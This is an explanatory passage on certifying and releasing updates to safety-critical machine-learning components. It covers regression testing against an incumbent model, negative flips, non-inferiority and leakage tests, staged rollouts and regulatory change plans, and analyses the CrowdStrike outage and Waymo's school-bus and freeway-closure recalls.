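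Assurance-case regression is a more rigorous way to find which parts of a safety case a change puts out of date. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) define these parts formally in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*. One of their templates proves a claim about a set of situations by dividing it into smaller sets, and is sound only if these cover the original set. If a car maker had divided "all permitted weather" into dry, rain and fog, and then permitted snow, checking this condition would show that snow was not covered.

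Their method also handles families of products. With 20 optional features, a manufacturer could sell up to a million variants, too many for separate safety cases, so the method analyses them all together and identifies which variants a change affects. Murphy and colleagues tried it on a product line of medical devices. The method relies on explicit models of the software, such as a diagram of a device's states and the steps between them. No such model exists for a large neural network, so the method could identify which claims about a retrained detector to re-examine but couldn't show whether they still hold.

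A team can also show that the model it proposes to release (the candidate) is at least as safe as the model now in service (the incumbent). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates that include comparative arguments and a pattern for repeated updates. Its case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it provides little information about machines that can injure people.

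Comparing a new version with the one it replaces saves work because the team can keep the parts of the safety argument that both versions share. But small losses can add up. If each update may increase the share of pedestrians missed by 0.1 percentage points, a detector that initially misses 1 percent can miss 3 percent after 20 updates, even though every update passed. Comparing each candidate with a fixed, fully validated version as well prevents this drift. The current version's safety case also has to be sound. If nobody justified its miss rate in fog, matching that rate doesn't justify the new version's performance in fog.

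## Testing a candidate model against the incumbent

Average accuracy can rise even though the candidate fails on inputs that the incumbent handled correctly, so a team has to compare the two models case by case. Suppose it runs both on the same 10,000 pictures, and accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent. The results could look like this:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 9,200 | 300 |
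| Incumbent wrong | 400 | 100 |

The candidate gets 400 pictures right that the incumbent got wrong, and gets 300 wrong that the incumbent got right. The averages show only the difference of 100. The 300 new errors, called negative flips, make up 3 percent of the pictures and three quarters of the candidate's errors. The two averages would be the same for any number of negative flips from 0 to 400.

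New errors can be more dangerous than old ones because people have had time to adapt to the old ones. If the incumbent performs poorly in fog, the car maker may already have disabled the function in those conditions, but nobody has taken precautions against the 300 new failures. The team should therefore look at what the pictures that caused them show.

Published negative flip rates may not be comparable because researchers divide by different totals. Some divide by all inputs, which gives 3 percent here. Others divide by the inputs the incumbent got right, which gives 3.2 percent here. If the incumbent were right only half the time, the second rate would be twice the first.

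### Training for fewer negative flips

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) showed that negative flips occur even without a real change to the model. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were right on 78.3 percent of the ImageNet test pictures, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2 percent of the pictures without improving average accuracy.

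Their remedy, focal distillation, trains the candidate to imitate the incumbent mainly where the incumbent is right. For each training picture, it adds a penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = (α + β·c) × D

D measures how far the candidate's output is from the incumbent's, and c is 1 if the incumbent got the picture right and 0 otherwise. The weight α applies to every picture, and β adds to it where the incumbent was right. When Yan and colleagues trained a small network twice on the same data, this method reduced negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent of the pictures, while the error rate stayed near 30 percent.

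Updates that add new classes are harder because they push the old classes closer together. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to the new classes' scores during training and removes it afterwards. The old classes get no bonus, so the network has to learn to separate them by a wider margin. The candidate is also trained to imitate both the incumbent and a second model trained separately on all the classes. On ImageNet, this reduced negative flips by about a third, from 9.2 to 6.1 percent, without raising the overall error rate, while two forms of focal distillation reached 7.6 and 8.1 percent. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that focal distillation was not designed to preserve resistance to attack, so the team also has to compare the two models on deliberately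 altered images.

Another approach, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes in a short review, keeps the old model running and chooses between the two models' answers for each input. It works only if some signal shows which new answers to distrust. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a signal in six real updates of language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence predicted negative flips well (0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. In service, nobody knows which questions those are, and across all the questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of inputs back to the old model. This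 clearly raised accuracy in one of the three cases they discuss, by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model's errors offset most or all of the benefit.

### Finding no harm and showing non-inferiority

Training can't remove all negative flips, so the team needs a rule for deciding whether a candidate is good enough to release. A common rule is to release it unless a test shows that it is worse. With a non-inferiority test, the team instead releases the candidate only if the test shows that it is not worse by more than a stated tolerance.

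The two rules differ most when there is little data. Under the first rule, a team can improve a bad candidate's chances of passing by testing it less. Suppose a candidate's detection rate for cyclists is 20 percentage points below the incumbent's, the team tolerates a drop of 5 points, and the test has so few cyclists that its standard error is 10 points. At 95 percent confidence, the first rule would block the candidate only if the team measured a drop of more than 21 points, so the candidate would pass 56 percent of the time. To pass the non-inferiority test, it would have to score at least 11 points better than the incumbent, which would happen about once in 1,200 tests. These probabilities come from a calculation in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026).

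Zhang and colleagues apply non-inferiority to each slice of the data, such as rainy nights or children.

1. Before the test, define the slices, the score and the tolerated drop in each slice, and keep an exact copy of the incumbent.
2. Use development data to build and choose a candidate, then freeze it.
3. Run both models on the same new examples from every slice.
4. Release the candidate only if it passes the non-inferiority test in every slice. Otherwise keep the incumbent.
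5. If the team repairs a rejected candidate, test it on new data.

Each slice can be tested at the full allowed error rate of 5 percent, because a candidate must pass every test to be accepted. A candidate that is too poor on rainy nights is accepted only if it wrongly passes the rainy-night test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time however many other slices there are. But the chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate grows with the number of slices, since it could fail any of the tests.

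In the simulations, the candidate's true score dropped by 0.022 on one slice, just beyond the tolerance of 0.02. Each slice had 512 examples. The table shows how often each rule allowed the release of this candidate in 20,000 trials.

| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Measured drop within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
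| Non-inferiority shown in every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The first rule gets worse with more slices because it requires stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms overall. The 99.7 percent figure applies to a candidate that barely exceeded the tolerance, so the rule would not necessarily miss a large drop as often.

Even a good test becomes unreliable when a team tests many candidates and releases any that passes. When all 100 candidates were slightly too poor, this approach released a bad one in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent error allowance by 100 reduced that to 3.0 percent.

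The method performed much worse with real models. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and tolerated a drop of 3 percentage points. In five runs, they continued training on only half of the digits, which damaged the networks, and then blended the old and new parameters to recover the loss. In five more, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 percent, and again blended the parameters. The test rejected every blend, so the procedure kept the incumbent in all ten runs.

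The cause was a lack of data, with only 35 to 37 test pictures per digit. The bound subtracts a safety margin of √(2 ln 20 / n) from the measured difference, where n is the number of pictures per digit. For 36 pictures, the margin is 41 percentage points. A candidate would have to beat the incumbent by 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is right about 95 percent of the time. If the two models scored equally in the test, the team would need about 6,700 pictures per digit to accept the candidate. Keeping the incumbent is a sensible default, but it also keeps any dangerous weakness the candidate would have fixed.

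### Labelling only the disagreements

The bound in the digits experiment is so demanding partly because it doesn't account for how often the two models agree. When they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs can't contribute to a difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 1 percent of inputs, the candidate's accuracy can be at most 1 percentage point lower than the incumbent's.

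*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a test on this fact. Both models process the same unlabelled inputs. If they clearly disagree less often than the tolerated drop, the candidate passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed tests on hundreds of model updates, 56 percent of the harmless updates passed with no labels. The updates that needed labels took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled inputs regardless of agreement.

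For a pedestrian detector, this could save much of the cost of labelling video. Testers still need to evaluate each subset of the data separately, because even if the two models disagree on only 1 percent of cases overall, those cases could include most of the children in wheelchairs.

### Declaring the change before training

An update is often meant to make the candidate disagree with the incumbent on some inputs. For example, a team that retrains its detector on reflective jackets wants different outputs for people wearing them and unchanged outputs for everything else. Usama and Qadir (2026) propose a test for such updates in *Where Did the Update Go*. Its results could serve as evidence for regulators that accept changes declared in advance.

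Before training, the developer defines the region of inputs where behaviour should change, called the declared change envelope. The developer then publishes a hash of the definition so that nobody can later redraw the region to include whatever changed. After training, the candidate and the incumbent process the same inputs. Every decision that differs outside the region counts as leakage, even if the new decision is better. The test needs no labels because it only compares the two models' decisions.

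If m is the share of inputs inside the region, λ_in the share of decisions that change there, and λ the share that change outside it, then:

total change = m·λ_in + (1 − m)·λ

In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained a language model to file science and technology news under business. The declared region, news classification, made up 8.9 percent of the inputs, and 23.7 percent of the decisions there changed. The intended change therefore affected 0.089 × 0.237, or 2.1 percent, of all decisions. A 2 percent limit on total change would have blocked this update even if no decisions outside the declared region had changed.

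The candidate actually changed 21.8 percent of the decisions outside the declared region, which adds 0.911 × 0.218, or 19.9 percentage points, to the overall rate of change. In total, about 22 percent of decisions changed, and only a tenth of those changes were inside the declared region. The developer also has to report m, because declaring every possible input would guarantee zero leakage but provide no information.

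### A test that can stop at any time

In the simplest case, the team applies the 3/p rule to changes instead of failures. If it checks 59 independent inputs from outside the region and finds no changes, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that leakage is below 5 percent, because if leakage were 5 percent, the chance of finding no changes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent.

A single change ends that test, and restarting it gives a bad update extra chances to pass, as with road tests. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound has a similar effect. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, recalculating such a bound after every five inputs wrongly certified 33 percent of updates whose leakage was at the limit, although the intended error rate was 5 percent.

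Their sequential test keeps a running score that starts at 1. For a limit of 5 percent, one version multiplies the score by 0.975/0.95, about 1.026, for each unchanged decision, and by 0.5 for each changed one. If the true leakage is 5 percent, the average multiplier is:

0.95 × (0.975/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1

With higher leakage, the average is below 1. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the score after every input and certify the update as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 116 inputs if nothing changes, and each change adds about 28.

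Usama and Qadir combine ten versions of the score, one of which assumes no leakage. The combination would certify a clean update at the 5 percent limit within 72 inputs, and an occasional change doesn't end the test. The inputs must be a random sample of what the model receives in use, which rules out successive video frames, and the team must not have used them to train or choose the candidate.

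### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. The table shows three kinds of update to two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the leakage after anchoring, a change to the training.

| Update | Decisions changed inside the region | Decisions changed outside it | Outside, with anchoring |
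|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical questions | 22.1% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal questions | 24.2% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news rule | 23.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical questions | 23.8% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal questions | 35.9% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news rule | 25.4% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Without anchoring, these updates kept only about 7 to 36 percent of their changes inside the declared region, and none could be certified even at 5 percent. Average accuracy showed little sign of the changes outside it. Outside its region, the Qwen medical update raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but 7.7 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong, with 4.4 percent fixed and 3.3 percent broken. This is almost the same pattern as in the 10,000 pictures.

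The news rule spread because science and technology was always option D in the training questions and business was always option C. The model partly learned to pick the letter C, and more than 80 percent of its changes outside the region were switches to C. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 percent. A similar problem could easily occur in a vision dataset.

Anchoring adds a penalty when the candidate's answer probabilities differ from the incumbent's on ordinary, unlabelled questions. Focal distillation applies its penalty to the training examples, where the update is meant to change the model's behaviour. In these experiments, focal distillation either leaked too much to certify or, with a heavier weight, removed most of the intended change. With anchoring, all three updates to both models could be certified at 5 percent after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions,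 though some needed a heavier penalty than the table shows. They passed again on questions that Usama and Qadir had held back until the end. The news rule kept its full effect, but the medical update lost part of its small gain on Qwen.

A model can be certified on average and still change seriously in one area. One anchored update, which taught the models false facts, changed only 5.3 percent of Qwen's decisions outside the region but about 90 percent of its answers to questions about closely related subjects. Each group that matters for safety therefore needs its own certificate. Anchoring also failed to bring Mistral-7B reliably below 5 percent. The experiments covered only language models. To use the method on a pedestrian detector, a team would first have to define a decision, such as whether the detector reports a person in the car's path, and then show that the method works.

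### The noise floor

Some changes between two test runs are unrelated to the update. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. If two answers have nearly equal scores, such a difference can change which one scores higher.

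Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who blame varying server load for most of the inconsistency in hosted language models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared results for the same input at 12 batch sizes, using a standard library for graphics processors. At 11 of them, the result differed from the one for a single request. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes the problem outside text generation, in a fixed text classifier whose predictions vary with how a server runs it.

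A team can measure this noise floor by running the incumbent twice on the same inputs with different batch sizes. In Usama and Qadir's tests, 0.4 to 1.2 percent of multiple-choice decisions changed, depending on the model. A team using ordinary software therefore cannot certify that leakage is much below 1 percent.

Even without an update, long answers vary much more than short ones, because one different word can change everything after it. On open-ended chat, changing the batch size altered the substance of 21 percent of Qwen's answers and 11 percent of Llama's, as judged by another language model. No update could be certified for open-ended chat, even with a 10 percent limit. A safety argument about an update should therefore concern decisions that software can compare, such as "close aisle 7", instead of free text.

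Repeat tests can miss variation in a model's outputs if they use only one batch size or input length. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) fixed one source of variation and got identical outputs every time at a given batch size, but about 39 percent of outputs still differed between batch sizes. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), a model showed no differences with 512-token inputs, but with 384-token inputs, differences affected more than half of the steps at two of the three batch sizes.

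Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes this source of noise but runs slower, and how much slower depends on how well engineers have written it. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 63 percent loss of speed in one matrix-multiplication test, while *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports a slowdown of a few percent with its own method. A detector in a car may avoid the batching problem by always processing one frame at a time. But if the team tests it on a server in batches of 64, the answers may differ slightly from those in the car.

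### Safe regions for the parameters

Another approach limits the update before training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region of parameter values in which the model provably keeps a required accuracy on its old task. A team can then train the model on any new data, as long as it moves the parameters back into the region if training takes them outside.

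Suppose a toy detector has two parameters, both 0.8, and detects a certain pedestrian as long as they add up to at least 1. Any pair in which both parameters are at least 0.5 is safe, so these pairs can serve as the certified region. If retraining gives 0.3 and 0.9, the method changes the pair to 0.5 and 0.9. The retrained pair was also safe, since it added up to 1.2, but it lay outside the region. The method gives up some good updates because simple regions are much easier to check.

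For a real network, software sets a lower and upper limit for each parameter and calculates the worst output that any combination within those limits could produce. It widens the limits as far as the required accuracy allows. The proof covers only a finite set of examples, so the method adds a statistical margin to account for new inputs from the same source.

These calculations become looser in deeper and wider networks, and the limits on the early layers can become so tight that those layers are effectively frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated all of a small digit classifier, but only the last layer of a larger image classifier. With large language models, they trained and updated a single layer on top of the models' unchanged output. A team could use the method to adjust a detector's last layer, but not yet to certify retraining the whole detector.

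The guarantee in these experiments also concerns average accuracy. A candidate inside the region can still have negative flips if it fixes enough other cases, so the team has to compare the two models case by case even with the proof.

### Testing the whole system

Even a candidate that passes these tests can make the system worse, because its own score may not measure what the next component needs. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, studied systems in which a search program finds passages of text and a language model answers questions from them. They replaced a keyword search with three newer neural ones. On one set of 3,452 questions, the best replacement found a relevant passage in its top ten results for 2,959 questions, up from 1,600 with the keyword search. The gain came from 1,422 questions for which only the new search found a relevant passage, minus 63 for which only the keyword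 search did.

The questions in another set each draw on more than one passage. When a search counted as successful if it found at least one of those passages, the same replacement broke 2.4 percent of the questions that had worked before. When the search had to find all of them, the replacement broke 12.3 percent. A language model can't answer from one fact when the question requires two, so the looser score missed most of the damage. Irankhah and Arif then gave the search results for the broken questions to an unchanged language model, and some of its answers went from right to wrong. They describe this as a limited check because it covered one dataset and one language model.

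Combining the old and new search results reduced the damage. Keeping the top ten from both searches caused no regressions by the looser measure, but gave the language model up to twice as much text to process. A car could similarly brake if either the old or the new detector reports a pedestrian. It would not miss any pedestrian the old detector catches, but it would brake for both detectors' false alarms and need enough computing power to run both networks.

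For a car, the whole-system test should compare the vehicle's behaviour under the two models. The team can replay recorded journeys through the full chain, first with the incumbent and then with the candidate, leaving the radar, runtime monitor and brake controller unchanged. It then counts the encounters in which the car would have braked in time with the incumbent but not with the candidate, and separately counts new cases of needless braking. The 3/p rule gives the number of independent encounters the team must replay without finding a worse outcome. Running the incumbent twice shows how many differences are noise.

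Replaying recorded drives works only until the candidate acts differently from the incumbent. If the candidate brakes half a second earlier, the recorded images no longer match what its camera would see, and the recording can't show whether the car behind would have stopped. To test what happens after that point, the team needs a simulator in which other road users can react, or a test track.

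## Releasing a change and watching it in service

Simulators and test tracks cover only the situations that engineers thought to include. A team therefore releases a candidate version in stages, so that a defect not found in testing harms as few people as possible before somebody notices it.

1. Run the candidate in shadow. It receives live inputs in ordinary vehicles and the team records its answers, but the incumbent stays in control.
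2. Before the candidate controls anything, write down the stopping rules and name the people who can apply them.
3. Put a small group of vehicles under the candidate's control, on the same mix of roads and weather as the rest. Keep a similar group on the incumbent, because snow or a public holiday can change the results of both.
4. Widen the release in steps, waiting at each one long enough to see the events that the rules count.
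5. Keep a way back to the old version and practise it on real vehicles. The old model needs its own confidence thresholds and monitor limits back as well.
6. Record which version each vehicle runs and when it changed. Otherwise nobody can tell which vehicles share a defect.

Rolling back to the previous version isn't always safe, because that version may lack a security patch or be unable to read a new map. In that case, the team has to restrict the function until it has a fix.

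### A stopping rule with numbers

Suppose the current version brakes hard for no reason once every 10,000 km. The team installs the new version in 50 cars that each drive 200 km a day, and watches them for ten days. If the new version is no worse, the cars should brake needlessly about ten times in those 100,000 km. The team decides in advance to stop the release at the 17th event. In the next step, 500 cars drive a million kilometres, and the limit is 121 events.

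| Candidate's true rate of needless braking | Chance of stopping in the first step | Chance of stopping in the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the incumbent | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| One and a half times as high | 34% | 99% |
| Twice as high | 78% | Nearly 100% |

The team can check the count every hour without raising the chance of a false stop, because the count never goes down. The percentages assume that events are independent, but one badly marked roadworks site could cause five events in an evening.

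Some events, such as a car driving through a closed lane, are so serious that the release should stop the first time one happens rather than at the 17th.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The best-known release without such steps involved no learned component. The US security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for attacks from inside the core of the operating system. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to every online computer running a recent version of Falcon. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

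CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a file that used 21 input values when Falcon supplied only 20, which made Falcon read beyond the end of the list. Earlier files of the same kind had worked because they ignored the 21st value. The program that checked new files also expected 21 values, so it did not catch the error.

CrowdStrike already let customers keep Falcon itself a version or two behind the latest, but this option didn't cover configuration files. Because the file crashed nearly every computer that used it, releasing it to ten computers first would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did little for computers that crashed each time they started, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Since then the company has released such files in stages.

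A maker of robots or cars can make the same mistake with a new map or a changed confidence threshold if its release procedure covers only "software".

### What a maker may change without new approval

Requiring new approval every time a model is retrained would leave known defects in service for longer, but if retraining never required approval, the product in use may no longer be the one the regulator approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans. A medical device manufacturer submits a plan listing the intended changes along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

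Under the FDA's final guidance on plans for changing AI in medical devices, published in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should have three parts. The first describes each change, such as retraining a program that flags suspected strokes so that it also works with a new scanner. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against fixed pass marks and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect one another. The device has to stay within its intended use, so the plan couldn't turn the stroke program into a tumour detector. If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

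Caption Guidance, software authorised in 2020 that helps users take ultrasound pictures of the heart, was an early example of a device with a predetermined change control plan. Through 2025, only a small minority of the more than 1,000 AI devices on the FDA's list had such a plan. Public records contain more information about which plans exist than about how often manufacturers have used them, because a change made under a plan needs no new submission.

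The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in service, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A provider that retrains a frozen model offline has to rely on the general definition instead. That definition probably exempts a planned retraining too, but a vague plan such as "we will improve the model from time to time" would be weak evidence that the change was planned.

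UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. An authority certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the certificate is valid for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything the authority approved, and record the result. Vehicles that receive updates over the air must be able to return to the previous version, or reach a safe state, if installation fails. This requirement does not cover a model that installs correctly but drives badly.

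| Rule | Allowed without new approval | Needs the regulator or a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | Listed changes that pass the agreed tests | Departures from the plan, and unlisted changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| EU AI Act | Planned and documented changes; unplanned ones that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the purpose |
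| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that don't affect approved characteristics | Updates that do, even if the manufacturer planned them years ahead |

The FDA's approach seems the best suited to learned components, because the regulator agrees to the test before anyone knows the result. A statistical certificate that an update changed little outside a declared region could serve as one of those tests. Under the other two rules, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its own change matters, and has a commercial reason to decide that it doesn't. None of the three limits how many machines may receive a permitted change at once.

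### Claims with alarms attached

A safety case contains predictions about how a system will perform in service, and a safety performance indicator tests one of them. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, defines the indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if the overall crash record is good. Lee and colleagues similarly propose linking claims to live measurements.

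The thresholds below are illustrative, and each comes with an action so that nobody has to negotiate one during an incident.

| Claim | Indicator and threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays stopped for a school bus with its signals on | One confirmed pass | Halt any rollout and find the cause |
| | Second pass with the same cause | Go back to the old version or keep away from school buses |
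| The detector misses no more than one stop sign in 500 | Misses, checked against a map, significantly above that rate | Slow down at mapped signs and retest the detector |
| Fog accounts for no more than 2 percent of driving | 4 percent in any month | Recalculate the failure budget |
| The reactor's controller rarely reaches the pressure limit | Two trips in a year | Return to the old controller |
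| Every vehicle runs an approved model | One unknown hash | Take the vehicle out of service |

Drift detection looks for changes in the inputs. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of inputs in each category during testing (e) with the share now (a):

PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

A drift alarm for a safety function needs separate limits for the conditions in which the component is weak, because a small overall shift in those conditions can bring a large rise in failures. Suppose fog rises from 0.1 to 1 percent of a car's driving, and the detector misses half of all stop signs in fog. Misses in fog then rise from 0.05 to 0.5 percent of all stop signs, well over a budget of 0.2 percent. The population stability index for this change is only 0.02, and teams often treat a value below 0.1 as no real change.

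Legally required reporting is slower. The AI Act will give providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died. In the United States, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but it doesn't cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

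### Waymo and the school buses

A change to one component of Waymo's software made a long-standing feature downstream of it dangerous. The feature was meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a release with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

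The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October an internal safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in steps from 5 to 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, which already had the repair. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

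NTSB, the federal accident investigator, notes that NHTSA had opened its own inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been earlier incidents, based on one incident and the roughly two million miles Waymo's fleet drives each week. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were operating. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

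A small first group would probably have missed this defect. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose the number is 3,000 and the new release mishandles one in 1,000. The whole fleet would make about three mistakes a week, but a first group with 1 percent of the cars would meet only 30 buses a week. By the 3/p rule, that group would need about 100 weeks for a 95 percent chance of at least one mistake. Shadow running across the whole fleet would need one week, and the mistake would be easy to spot because the candidate would output a command to set off while the incumbent kept the car stopped.

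Violations continued after the repair. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that cameras recorded one on 19 December. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes another, based on the NTSB's preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

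In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports the company's reply that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. Most of the incidents could have happened after the repair even if the rate had fallen, because that period was about a year and the period before it about two months. Comparing the two periods would require the number of violations per bus encountered in each.

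The repair may well have removed the fault that the engineers found, but on the available evidence it did not remove the hazard. The January car stopped correctly and then relied on a person who was wrong. A test that repeated only the original fault would not have caught this error, so the indicator should count every passed bus, whatever the cause.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, at first for a small share of riders. One of its engineering directors had already said that construction and police activity differ on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), and both later caused trouble.

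In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, added measures to deal with closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave more weight to avoiding some other hazard. The company paused freeway rides again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, began installing new software on 16 June, and resumed freeway rides on 25 June.

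A fault in shared software can repeat quickly, as it did in seven cars in one day. Every car with the same software may misread a row of cones in the same way, whereas one human driver's misreading is a single mistake.

The June repair didn't solve the problem. Waymo had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. A video of it spread widely, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

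Waymo then narrowed its operating conditions to keep its cars away from closures. Three days later, on 9 November, three more drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). In April, according to NHTSA, Waymo had added weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy for cars that drove into standing water. In May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets. Narrowing the operating conditions is the fastest repair available, but it works only if a person or system can tell when a car is about to leave them, and a map can't show a closure that nobody has reported.

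California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets the same day and kept driving on city streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the latest incidents came after corrective actions that followed the incidents in May. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, said the ban was firmer than regulators' earlier actions, in New York Times remarks quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

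On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each appearing to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns hand signals at junctions. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

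Waymo told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). It also stresses that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and its record on injuries is good. Its account has some merit, because Waymo owns its cars, knows what each one runs, and can update or restrict all of them within days, whereas an ordinary recall depends on owners visiting a garage. But Waymo returned to freeways twice in 2026 with measures that proved inadequate. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that road workers are safe, because about two dozen entries into closed lanes are too few to show that the next one won't hit a worker.

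Waymo has to show the department that its corrective actions work before it can return to California's freeways. It is still testing on freeways outside the state with specialists behind the wheel. The number of closures those cars encounter will matter more than the miles they drive. If the standard were fewer than one wrong entry per 1,000 closures, the company would need to handle about 3,000 different closures without a mistake, all with the software it intends to release.
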